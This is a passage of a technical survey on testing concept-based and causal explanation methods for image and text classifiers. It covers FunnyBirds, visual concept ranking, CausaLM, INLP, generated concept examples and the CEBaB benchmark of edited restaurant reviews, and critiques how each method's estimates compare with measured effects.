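ProtoPNet explains a classification by matching patches of the image to stored examples. Its correlation was negative, so the parts it rated highly tended to matter less. Of its patches, 26.3% didn't touch any of the bird's five parts, and another 18.5% covered four or five of them.

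BagNet is a network that classifies small patches and adds up the evidence, so its explanation follows directly from how it computes the score. Even so, the correlation was only 0.52, perhaps because removing a part also changes what the neighbouring patches show.

The reference effects come from removing one part at a time, so they can understate how much the network relies on a part. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are used, so two or three parts are often enough to identify a species. If the beak and the tail are each sufficient, removing either one changes little, even though the network uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference effects assume a simplified model that handles each part separately. Some of the low correlations may therefore be due to the reference effects rather than the explanation methods.

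FunnyBirds also tests methods that highlight regions or match patches. It doesn't test concept vectors. Removing a beak shows whether its presence matters, but not whether its shape or colour does.

### Ranking concepts by importance

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, by Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), tests a method based on concept vectors against measured effects. The method is used to explain versions of OpenFlamingo, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

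Visual concept ranking uses a second model, CLIP, to rate how well any word fits each image, so it doesn't need TCAV's sets of example images. A linear regression then finds the direction in the explained model's activations that best predicts these ratings. The concept's importance is the average derivative of the model's output, such as the log-probability of the answer "malignant", along this direction. The method can rank 20,000 words in about a minute and a half.

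To test the method, Janizek and colleagues drew images with eight pairs of features, such as red and green, square and circle, or left and right. They trained OpenFlamingo to label the images "positive" or "negative", and varied the correlation between each feature and the label from −1 to +1 in five steps. With ten repetitions, this gave 800 comparisons between an estimated importance and a measured effect.

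The measured effect is the average probability of "positive" for images with the feature, minus the average for images without it. This is the same subtraction as in ConExp, which gave misleading results for the bars. It works here because the test set contains every combination of the two features equally often, so the effect of one feature isn't mixed with the effect of the other.

Across all 800 comparisons, the correlation between estimate and effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the two pairs about position (left and right, top and bottom) had no significant positive correlation.

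The results for two of the successful pairs probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the words after seeing the ranking. "Empty" and "filled" did not rank as important, so the researchers used "loops" and "spots" from the top of the ranking instead. They likewise replaced "striped" and "solid" with "bars" and "cube".

A simpler baseline, which only correlates CLIP's ratings with the model's outputs, did slightly better on these balanced images. The researchers therefore designed a second experiment in which correlation would mislead. In training, feature A appeared in all positive images and no negative ones, while feature B appeared in 10% of positive and 90% of negative images. In the images used for the explanation, B appeared in 80% of positive and 20% of negative images.

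Visual concept ranking gave B a negative importance for 92% of the 60 models, compared with 18% for the baseline. Janizek and colleagues count a negative value as correct, which assumes that the models learned to treat B as evidence against "positive". But feature A alone predicts the label perfectly, so some models may have ignored B, as Goyal and colleagues' network ignored the colour of the 90/10 bars, and for those models the correct importance is zero. The experiment is still good evidence that the baseline follows the correlations in the images it is given, and that visual concept ranking follows them much less.

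### Purple dots on healthy skin

Janizek and colleagues then applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, which OpenFlamingo had to classify as benign or malignant. Here they had no measured effects to compare with the ranking.

The words "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) were among those that raised the probability of "malignant". The photographs that best matched these words mostly showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, so ink is a sign that a doctor was already suspicious. The words were significant for darker skin in every setting, but for lighter skin only when the prompt contained no example diagnoses.

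To test this prediction, the researchers generated pictures of healthy skin, added four purple dots to each and compared the model's output with and without the dots. The dots changed the output in exactly the settings where the ranking had predicted an effect. This is a proper intervention because the same picture appears with and without dots, though the skin has no lesion to classify.

Two further tests are less conclusive because they compared separate sets of generated pictures, which may have differed in more than their backgrounds. Words such as "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant", and the model did give lower probabilities to pictures with a face or scalp in the background than to pictures of plain skin.

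The researchers confirmed three predictions from a ranking of thousands of words. They describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses that people must then check, which seems the right way to use it. The labels alone would have misled a reader, since neither "tattoo" nor "purpura" means ink from a surgical pen.

Nicolson and colleagues got more discouraging results when they applied TCAV to a melanoma classifier. When they contrasted images of a medical concept with random images, the linear classifier used to derive each concept vector was right only 50–65% of the time. Using images without the concept as the contrast raised this to 60–75%, but the resulting vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other vector. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores, even though many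 of the scores had looked medically plausible and agreed across layers.

### A causal model joined to a learned generator

Making a person in a picture look older requires an image generator and a decision about what else changes with age. The framework by Bjøru and colleagues handles these separately. A structural causal model M specifies how the concepts z affect one another. A generator α turns the concepts into an image, x = α(z, w), where w covers everything the concepts don't specify, such as the background. The classifier h then labels the image.

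To explain the label of a photograph, one first determines its z and w. Changing a concept C to c′ in the causal model gives a probability for each new combination of concepts z′. The generator draws every combination, and the classifier labels the drawings. The probability that the label flips is

P(flip) = Σ P(z′ | do(C = c′), z) · [h(α(z′, w)) = new label],

where the bracket is 1 if the classifier gives the new label and 0 if it doesn't.

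In one example, the generator drew a young woman as an old woman in four versions, with and without grey hair and with and without glasses. The classifier called her young in the version with neither and old in the other three. The probability that it would have called her old if she were old is therefore the causal model's probability that age would have given her grey hair, glasses or both, which is only 0.121. If all concepts were independent, ageing would not change her hair colour or whether she wore glasses, and the probability would be 0.

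The equation for grey hair uses its noise term to sort people into types. In the model, 77.4% of people never go grey, 15.1% go grey in old age if they are men, 7.1% go grey in old age regardless of gender, and the rest follow rarer patterns. A young woman without grey hair would therefore have a probability of about 0.07 of being grey if she were old. The percentages come from photographs of celebrities, few of whom have grey hair. With percentages for the general population, the woman's probability of being classified as old would probably be higher, even with the same classifier.

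A counterfactual from this framework is right only if several conditions hold:

- **The causal model is correct.** Bjøru and colleagues let a language model choose the direction of most causal arrows. They warn that for rare observations, two models that fit the data equally well can give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.
- **The remainder w is independent of the concepts.** StarGAN, the generator they use, takes the entire original photograph as w. The old hair colour is still in it, and the generator has to overwrite every trace.
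- **The generator changes only what it should.** StarGAN knows only two ages, young and old. When it redraws a youngish person of forty with grey hair, it may also make the face younger, and the classifier responds to both changes.
- **The list of concepts is long enough.** If two concepts go together in the photographs and only one is on the list, the generator may draw both under the name of one. The classifier learned from the same photographs, so it may rely on the unlisted concept, and the explanation would then credit the wrong one.

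The researchers checked the generator mainly by looking at its pictures, and one of their results suggests that this was not enough. Among young women whom a second classifier had labelled unattractive, adding a five o'clock shadow changed the label to "attractive" in 13.9% of cases. It seems more likely that the generator also smoothed the faces or made them look younger than that the classifier prefers women with stubble. Redrawing each photograph with all its concepts unchanged would show how often redrawing alone changes the label.

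This uncertainty also affects their comparison with TCAV. For the "attractive" label, TCAV gave arched eyebrows the highest score of any concept, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. But when the generator arched the eyebrows, the label flipped for only 3.4% of women and 0.3% of men. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV's vector also picks up other features that often appear with arched eyebrows, which fits the results from Elements. However, a concept can raise the classifier's score without taking it past the threshold for changing the label. These photographs have no reference effects, so how much of the gap is due to error in TCAV is unknown.

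The framework provides a good reason to report total effects. If age is the only concept on the list, its whole effect on the classifier counts as direct. Adding grey hair and glasses to the list makes part of that effect indirect, and if the list covered every visible sign of age, the direct effect would be zero. The total effect is the same in all three cases. A direct effect therefore means little unless the explanation specifies which other concepts were held fixed.

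### Generated images as concept examples

Image generators can also supply the example pictures that TCAV needs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such pictures can replace real ones. They had three generators (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1) produce 200 pictures of each of 41 concepts, from "striped" to "cast iron". They then computed concept vectors from the real and the generated pictures in four image classifiers.

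The average cosine similarity between the real and generated vectors was between 0.54 and 0.59, where 1 means the same direction. It varied widely by concept. With Stable Diffusion, it was 0.89 for "cloister" and 0.28 for "cast iron". Generated pictures of a concept also resembled one another more than real ones did, so they probably miss some of the concept's real-world variety.

Astolfi and colleagues compared the explanations using Visual-TCAV, a variant that estimates the size of a concept's contribution. Replacing real examples with generated ones changed the importance scores by about 0.04 on average. When they had GPT-Image-1 remove the concept from the classified photographs, the scores based on real examples fell by only 0.031 on average. Changing the examples therefore affected the scores about as much as removing the concept, although the comparison is rough because the 0.04 figure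 ignores the direction of each change. With generated examples, removing the concept lowered the scores by only 0.013 to 0.016.

The removal experiment also provides a partial check against the classifiers' behaviour. The more removing a concept lowered the importance score, the more it tended to lower the classifier's probability for the class, with a rank correlation of 0.66. But some edits affected more than one concept. For example, the researchers asked the generator to remove roundness from photographs of golf balls, which would probably also remove much of what makes them recognisable as golf balls.

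Because the study treats the real pictures as the standard, it shows that generated examples give different explanations but not whether those explanations are worse. Real photographs of a concept contain other features correlated with it, and a generator prompted to fill the frame with stripes might omit some of them. Drawings with a planted concept could settle which explanations are more accurate. One would compute a vector for "red" from real photographs and another from generated ones, then compare the scores from both with the effect of recolouring the bars.

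## Templated sentences and the removal of a concept from a representation

A bar's colour can be changed without affecting its orientation, but few concepts in a text can be changed so cleanly. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a newspaper commentary on a speech by Donald Trump and a classifier that labels articles as positive or negative. Deleting Trump's name isn't enough to test whether his presence affects the label. The commentary also mentions his opponents and predecessors, and its author chose adjectives such as "petty" and "masterful" with him in mind, so a classifier could probably still identify him as the subject. Replacing him with another politician would require rewriting most of the article.

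In 2021, text generators could not reliably rewrite text this way, and paying people to do it was expensive. Feder and colleagues therefore changed the text's representation instead of the text itself. The representation is the list of numbers that a language model computes from a text and passes to a classifier. They also built datasets to test whether this method gives the right answer.

### Four datasets, three with counterfactuals

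Two of the datasets consist of online reviews, which the classifier labels as positive or negative. In one, the concept is the presence of adjectives. A program tags every word's part of speech and deletes the adjectives, so "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table". In the other, the concept is a topic, a group of words that tend to occur together. Deleting a topic's words would make the text ungrammatical, so this dataset has no counterfactuals.

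The other two datasets concern gender and race. They extend an older collection of very short sentences to 33,738, built from 42 templates. A program fills each template with a name and an emotion word, and the classifier identifies the mood, such as joy or anger. The researchers included ambiguous emotion words and added phrases about places and family members to stop the classifier from just memorising emotion words.

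A typical sentence is "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". Its counterfactual for gender is "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym", and its counterfactual for race replaces Sara with Nia. Only the name and pronouns change, so the measured effect is direct.

Each dataset comes in three versions, called balanced, gentle and aggressive, with increasingly strong correlations between the concept and the label. For gender, the correlations are 0.001, 0.074 and 0.245.

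### Training a language model to forget

The explained model is a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To estimate the effect of gender, CausaLM produces a second version of BERT that cannot detect gender:

1. A copy of BERT continues its original training, which consists mainly of predicting hidden words. This preserves its general knowledge of language.
2. At the same time, a small added classifier learns to predict the treated concept, gender, from BERT's representation. BERT learns to make this classifier fail.
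3. Another added classifier learns to predict a control concept, race. BERT learns to help this one, so the representation keeps the information about race.
4. The researchers train a new mood classifier on the altered BERT and compare its predictions with those of the explained model on the same sentences.

The first three steps take place together. BERT's training minimises

L = L(words) + L(next sentence) + L(control) − λ · L(treated),

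where each L on the right is the error on one task and λ sets the weight of forgetting. Because of the minus sign, BERT does better when the gender classifier does worse. The control task is there because concepts can be correlated. If most of the women in the data had African-American names, BERT might also lose information about race while forgetting gender.

For adjectives, the added classifier predicts whether a hidden word is an adjective. The control task is to label the part of speech of all the other words.

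The estimated effect is

(1/n) · Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ(xᵢ) − p′ₖ(xᵢ)|,

where pₖ and p′ₖ are the probabilities that the original and the new classifier assign to class k, and n is the number of test texts. If the probabilities for three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect for that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The reference effect is the same sum, but it compares the original classifier's predictions for a text and its counterfactual.

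This differs from the CaCE defined earlier, in which a rise for one text can offset a fall for another. Here all changes count as positive, so the result shows how much a concept matters on average but not in which direction.

### Estimates and reference effects

The table compares CausaLM with the non-causal baseline ConExp and with INLP, a method that erases a concept by linear projection.

| Concept | Version | Reference effect | CausaLM | ConExp | INLP |
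|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
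| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.04 of the reference values. That error is small relative to the large effects, but for race in the balanced data the estimate is three times the reference. The method can tell a strong effect from a weak one, but it's less useful for deciding whether a weak effect exists.

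The comparison with ConExp is partly unfair. Deleting the adjectives from a favourable review probably makes the classifier less certain that it is favourable, and deleting them from an unfavourable review has the opposite effect. These changes add up in the reference effect, but ConExp averages the outputs first, so they cancel. It could therefore be close to zero for adjectives even without any confounding. (Its value for race in the balanced data may also be a misprint, since the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.02 to 0.014.)

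Another baseline, TPR-GAP, compares the classifier's accuracy on texts with and without the concept. Its scale differs from that of the reference effect, so only the trend is informative. For gender, TPR-GAP is 0.003 in both the balanced and the aggressive data, although the reference effect more than doubles between them. INLP greatly overestimates every effect of gender and race, possibly because it has no control task to preserve other information.

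CausaLM's estimates are also too high in five of the six cases for gender and race. One likely reason is that it compares two separately trained classifiers. Even if both used the same representation, their predictions would differ a little, and these differences would not cancel out because the estimate uses their absolute values. Feder and colleagues define a comparison that would measure this effect, using a BERT with the same further training but no forgetting, though they leave it out of their main tables.

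To check whether the forgetting worked, a classifier was trained to find gender in the altered representation. It did only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Forgetting also reduced the mood classifier's reliance on gender. After training on the aggressive data, the mood classifier built on the altered representation was right on 97.1% of the balanced test sentences, compared with 92.4% for one built on ordinary BERT.

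For topics, the researchers could only check whether the estimates were plausible. In the balanced data, the estimated effect of the film topic was largest for film reviews (0.207) and smallest for electronics (0.140). This order is expected, but a method that only tracked how often the topic occurs would probably produce it too.

### How exact a templated swap is

Feder and colleagues acknowledge that the templates cover a narrow range of language. Gender appears only in the name and pronouns, whereas in a real article it might also influence which achievements the writer mentions. A method can do well on the templates without handling these indirect signs of gender.

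The explained model may also behave differently on realistic texts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding details such as a company's culture or a selective hiring policy brought back race and gender biases of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests. Effect sizes measured on templates are therefore weak evidence about effects in real applications.

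The artificiality of templated sentences matters less for testing explanation methods, because the reference effect only has to be right for the sentences in the test. An estimate of 0.591 for an effect of 0.014 is wrong even if the sentences are artificial. Templates therefore provide stronger evidence against a method that fails than for one that succeeds.

Even with templates, the swap is exact only if it is clear which words belong to the concept. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested this with a language model that judges how urgently emergency patients need care. Changing both a patient's name and the words indicating gender altered 11.7% of the model's decisions, while changing only the gender words altered 19.2%. Changing only the name, to another of the same gender, altered 18.5%, so many of the altered decisions had nothing to do with gender.

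The same problem affects Feder and colleagues' reference effects, because they draw each replacement name at random from a list. Replacing Sara with Nia changes both the race that the name suggests and the name itself. Any change in output caused by the particular name adds to the reference effect, since all changes count as positive. One could measure this by replacing Sara with another name from Sara's list. The effect of race in the balanced data is only 0.014, and the name alone might account for much of it.

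### Removing a concept or changing its value

A more serious objection is that CausaLM removes a concept, while the counterfactuals for gender and race change its value. Replacing "Sara" with "Dan" shows what the classifier would predict if the person were a man instead of a woman, whereas removing gender shows what it would predict if it had no information about the person's gender.

Swapping one value of a concept for another and removing the concept can have effects of different sizes. Suppose the probability of "joy" is 0.7 for Sara and 0.5 for Dan. A classifier without access to gender might give 0.6 for both. Swapping the names then changes the probability by 0.2, while removing gender changes it by only 0.1. Removal can also have the larger effect. If a filter blocks every comment about religion, swapping Christians for Muslims changes nothing, but removing religion would let the comment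 through.

Feder and colleagues list this as a limitation but reply that the estimates are close to the reference effects. The objection does not apply to adjectives, because the counterfactual reviews have no adjectives, and the estimates for adjectives are within 7% of the reference. The close match is harder to explain for gender and race. If removal usually has about half the effect of a swap, the estimate for gender in the aggressive data should be near 0.105, but it is 0.241. Differences between the two separately trained classifiers may account for the rest, in which case the match is partly a coincidence. The results for adjectives are therefore better evidence for the method.

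Removal is also harder to carry out inside a model. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues studied how BERT chooses between "lock" and "locks" after a phrase such as "the boy with the keys". They compared INLP, which removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural, with AlterRep, a method from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) that changes singular to plural. Both methods used the same classifiers to locate this information in the representation.

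Canby and colleagues trained separate classifiers to check whether each method made the intended change completely and whether it left the grammatical number of the other noun ("keys") unchanged. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, AlterRep scored 0.83 and INLP 0.46 in BERT's last layer. INLP disturbed the other noun's number slightly less, but its removal of the target concept was far from complete.

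Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the reason. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The classifiers used to check the removal were therefore not trained on representations of such sentences, and may be inaccurate on them. So part of INLP's low score may come from the difficulty of checking a removal.

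### Comparing changed representations with changed texts

CausaLM depends on a classifier to locate the concept in the representation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier may also use other features correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. TCAV's vector for "red" probably also reflected features correlated with red.

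In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training of the kind CausaLM uses left part of the concept in the representation, and even made a classifier that had ignored the concept begin to use it. They also show that the added classifier can have the same accuracy on a representation that still contains the concept as on one that doesn't, so low accuracy on gender is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems. They did not test CausaLM itself. Its control task should limit the damage to other concepts, but doesn't ensure that all traces of the treated concept disappear.

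Nguyen and Tan (2025) compared the two kinds of intervention directly in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had two small language models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, decide on invented university and job applications in which only the name suggested the applicant's race. They searched for a part of the internal representation that had the same effect as the name. Replacing this part with the corresponding part from another applicant led to the same decision as changing the name in up to 85% of cases for Gemma and 72% for LLaMA. Guessing would give about 50%, since they balanced the test cases.

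The agreement is substantial, but the researchers had trained the method to reproduce the effect of changing names. The part they replaced in Gemma also had 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions, so it may have carried information about more than race.

Removing it altogether worked less reliably. It reduced Gemma's racial bias in university admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone, as did removing a random part of the same size. Replacing the part with its average across all races reduced the bias in both tasks and changed the overall acceptance rate by no more than 5 percentage points. This fits Canby and colleagues' explanation, since a representation containing the average is probably closer to what the model normally processes than one with the part missing. However, averaging lowered the acceptance rate by 37 percentage points when the applications were written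 as bulleted lists instead of running text.

Context can reverse an intervention's effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a change to the representation that biased a model towards factual answers had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras. The effect was more consistent in a conversation about consciousness. An intervention whose effect matches that of a change to the text in one context therefore needs to be tested again in others.

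Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a more general result about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations. Under fairly realistic assumptions, the probability that any text would produce exactly the same internal state as steering is zero, because the possible texts correspond to separate points in a continuous space and a shifted point almost never lands on another one. This result doesn't directly cover CausaLM, which retrains the model instead of adding a vector. It also leaves open the possibility that a text produces nearly the same state and the same output, which would be enough to estimate a concept's effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering and added text as two ways of shifting the same belief in a model.

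*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) proposes turning the altered representation back into text. People can then read the text to check whether the intervention changed anything besides the intended concept.

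## Restaurant reviews edited by people

Feder and colleagues altered a language model's internal representation partly because paying people to rewrite texts was expensive. A year later, two of them joined Abraham and others in building CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), a dataset of edited restaurant reviews. The team paid crowdworkers 25 cents per edit to change one aspect of a review and leave the rest alone.

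### Lobster, decor and a rude waiter

The project started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. It covers four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. A review can be positive or negative about each, or leave it unknown. The workers' task was to write the review that the diner would have written if one of these had been different. Abraham and colleagues illustrate this with an invented review, which is shorter than most of the real ones:

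| Edit goal | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food unknown | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Noise negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

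The editing produced 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text for the four concepts, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. A label counts if at least three of the five agree. By this standard, 99% of the edits achieved their goal, and 88% of the texts have a clear star rating.

Two versions of a review that differ in the label of only one concept form an edit pair. The model being explained processes both, and the difference between its outputs is the reference value for the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE).

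All versions of a review are in the same part of the data, so no test review has another version in the training set. The standard training set contains 1,755 texts, with only one version of each review. Otherwise a model could learn the effect of food directly by comparing a review with its edited copies, which ordinary training data would not allow. The researchers trained several models to predict the star rating, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network.

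### Effects on the stars and on BERT

People rated every version, so CEBaB provides a concept's effect on the star rating as well as on a model's output. The table gives both effects in stars, using the rating to which BERT assigns the highest probability.

| Concept | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
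| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The effects do rank in the same order, with food having the largest effect and noise the smallest on both BERT's predictions and people's ratings. However, changes in service shift BERT's predictions by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by only 0.98, so an explanation of BERT should report 1.42.

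The two columns are only roughly comparable, so the difference may not mean that BERT overrates service. For any fixed set of reviews, the change from negative to positive must equal the change from negative to unknown plus the change from unknown to positive. In people's ratings for service, those two smaller changes add up to 1.44 (0.91 + 0.53), but the change from negative to positive is 0.98, so the averages must come from different sets of reviews. BERT's figures nearly add up (0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34, compared with 1.42).

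### Three ways to measure an explanation's error

A model that predicts star ratings outputs one probability per rating, so an effect is a list of changes in probability. Let t be the measured effect for an edit pair and e the explanation method's estimate. The ICaCE error is the average distance between t and e over all pairs, and Abraham and colleagues report it for three distances:

L2 distance = ‖t − e‖

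Cosine distance = 1 − (t · e) ÷ (‖t‖ ‖e‖)

Norm difference = | ‖t‖ − ‖e‖ |

Here ‖t‖ is the length of t, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a model sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and an edit changes the three probabilities by t = (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The explanation's estimate of this change is e = (−0.2, 0, 0.2). The lengths of t and e are 0.71 and 0.28, so the norm difference is about 0.42. The L2 distance is the length of t − e = (−0.3, 0, 0.3), which is also about 0.42. The cosine distance is 0 because the two vectors point in the same direction.

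Cosine distance ignores the size of an effect, so it gives this estimate a perfect score even though the estimate is less than half the true effect. Norm difference ignores direction, so it would be 0 for an estimate of (0.5, 0, −0.5), which implies that the edit made the review more negative when it actually made the review more positive. L2 distance depends on both size and direction but doesn't show which is wrong. It is 0.71 both for an estimate of no effect and for (−1, 0, 1), which has the right direction but twice the right size.

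### How the methods arrive at an estimate

The simplest method in the comparison, which Abraham and colleagues call Approx, compares the original review with a different existing one. To estimate how better service would change the model's output for the lobster review, it needs a review that is positive about food, ambiance and service and doesn't mention noise. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) give the example "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. The estimate is the model's output for the matching review minus its output for the original. Approx doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it needs labels for all four concepts, which a separate classifier predicts from the text.

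S-Learner comes from research on treatment effects. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) explains that the S stands for "single" because one model predicts the outcome both with and without the treatment. For CEBaB, that model is a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the four concept labels. The estimate is the difference between the regression's predictions before and after one label is changed. Because the regression includes the other three concepts, they can't distort the estimate the way they distort ConExp, the plain difference between averages. But the estimate depends only on the labels, so a review that calls the food disgusting gets the same estimate as one that calls it mediocre if both are labeled negative for food and their other labels match.

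INLP (iterative nullspace projection) works on the representation that the language model passes to its final classifier. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it to remove information such as gender. In the simplest case it repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation x. Let w be the direction it uses, scaled to length 1.
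2. Remove that direction from every representation: x′ = x − (w · x)w.
3. Train a new classifier on x′ and continue until no linear classifier does better than chance.

The effect is the change in the output when the altered representation replaces the original one. Like CausaLM, INLP can therefore only estimate what happens when a concept becomes unknown. It also removes only what a linear classifier can find. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy in detecting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still detected it with 85.0% accuracy.

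ConceptSHAP starts from a set of concept vectors like those in TCAV. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, first measure how much of the explained model's accuracy remains if only its activations along these vectors are available:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the full model − chance).

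They then divide the completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Suppose food alone reaches a completeness of 0.6, service alone 0.3 and both together 0.8. Food adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after service, so its share is the average, 0.55, and service gets the remaining 0.25. To get an estimate for each review, Abraham and colleagues replaced accuracy with the class probabilities for that review.

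### A borrowed review beats most of the methods

The table shows the results for BERT, with lower numbers being better. The random baseline is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Access to the model | Information about the review and the change | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Outputs | All concept labels, old and new value | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
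| S-Learner | Outputs | All concept labels, old and new value | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| ConExp | Outputs | Old and new value | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Weights | None | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Training procedure | None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Weights | None | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Weights | None | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random | – | – | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

No published method clearly beat Approx, and most were clearly worse on at least one distance. This is a more accurate summary than Abraham and colleagues' claim that Approx won on both direction and size. Approx has the lowest norm difference by a wide margin, but it practically ties with INLP and S-Learner on cosine distance, and S-Learner is better on L2 distance. For GPT-2, S-Learner matches or beats Approx on all three distances, give or take 0.01.

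This result still reflects badly on methods that examine the model's weights, because Approx has no theory behind it. But the L2 distances are high for almost every method, including Approx. TCAV's cosine distance of 1.00 means that its estimates were not consistently related to the true direction. Its L2 distance and norm difference are nearly equal, which suggests that the estimates were close to zero. If so, a method that always reported no effect would have an L2 distance of about 0.8 for BERT, and Approx is no better than that. The evidence is clearer for the LSTM, where CausaLM's L2 distance and norm difference were both 0.76 and its cosine distance was 1.00, so its estimates must have been practically zero. Approx's L2 distance was 0.86, so its estimates were further from the measured effects than CausaLM's.

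Approx does much better when BERT only classifies reviews as positive or negative. Its L2 distance is 0.19, compared with 0.31 for both TCAV and S-Learner. Abraham and colleagues were puzzled that TCAV did well on this version of the task but worse than random on the others. TCAV would do well here if its estimates were near zero, because most edits don't turn a positive review into a negative one, so the true effects are often close to zero too.

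Approx's L2 distance is high partly because each borrowed review has its own peculiarities. Gat and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over ten borrowed reviews. For BERT, this lowered the L2 distance from 0.81 to 0.68 and the cosine distance from 0.58 to 0.48, but barely changed the norm difference.

### An uneven contest

Suppose a review is positive about the food. Approx, S-Learner and ConExp can give different estimates for changing this to negative and changing it to unknown. The other four methods give the same estimate for both, because they don't take the new value as an input. INLP and CausaLM are designed only for changes to unknown, which make up two of the six possible changes for each concept, so they are bound to do badly on some of the other four.

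Abraham and colleagues acknowledge these differences and use them to explain the ranking. They consider INLP promising because it achieves a low cosine distance without this information. However, that result depends on the model, as INLP's cosine distance is 0.58 for RoBERTa but 1.00 for GPT-2.

CEBaB also tests how well adapted versions of several methods predict the effect for one review, which the original methods were not designed to do. TCAV and ConceptSHAP describe how a model treats a whole class or dataset, and CausaLM was meant to estimate an average effect. Their failure on this test is a good reason not to use them for single reviews, but it is weaker evidence about how well they rank concepts across a dataset. The fairest comparison in the table is between Approx and S-Learner, which receive the same information, and neither is better overall.

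The cosine distance favours Approx in another way. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) replaced the borrowed review with one chosen completely at random. This gave a cosine distance of 0.53 for BERT, lower than the 0.60 they report for Approx.

This probably happens because the measured effect and the estimate both subtract the model's output for the original review. Suppose the model assigns all its probability to four stars for the original, two for the edited version and five for the random review. The true effect then moves all the probability from four stars to two, and the estimate moves it from four to five. Both lists contain −1 for four stars, so the cosine distance is only 0.5, even though the estimate shows the rating rising when it fell. A cosine distance of about 0.6 therefore doesn't show that Approx estimates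 the direction of the effect correctly. The matching labels mainly help with the size of the effect, where the norm difference was 0.44 for Approx and 0.55 for the random review.

### Learning from pairs of reviews

None of these methods learned from edited reviews. Wu and colleagues wanted to know how much better an explanation method could be if it learned from them. Their causal proxy model starts as a copy of the explained model. They train it further to match the explained model's output on ordinary reviews and to predict how the explained model would respond to an edited version without seeing that version.

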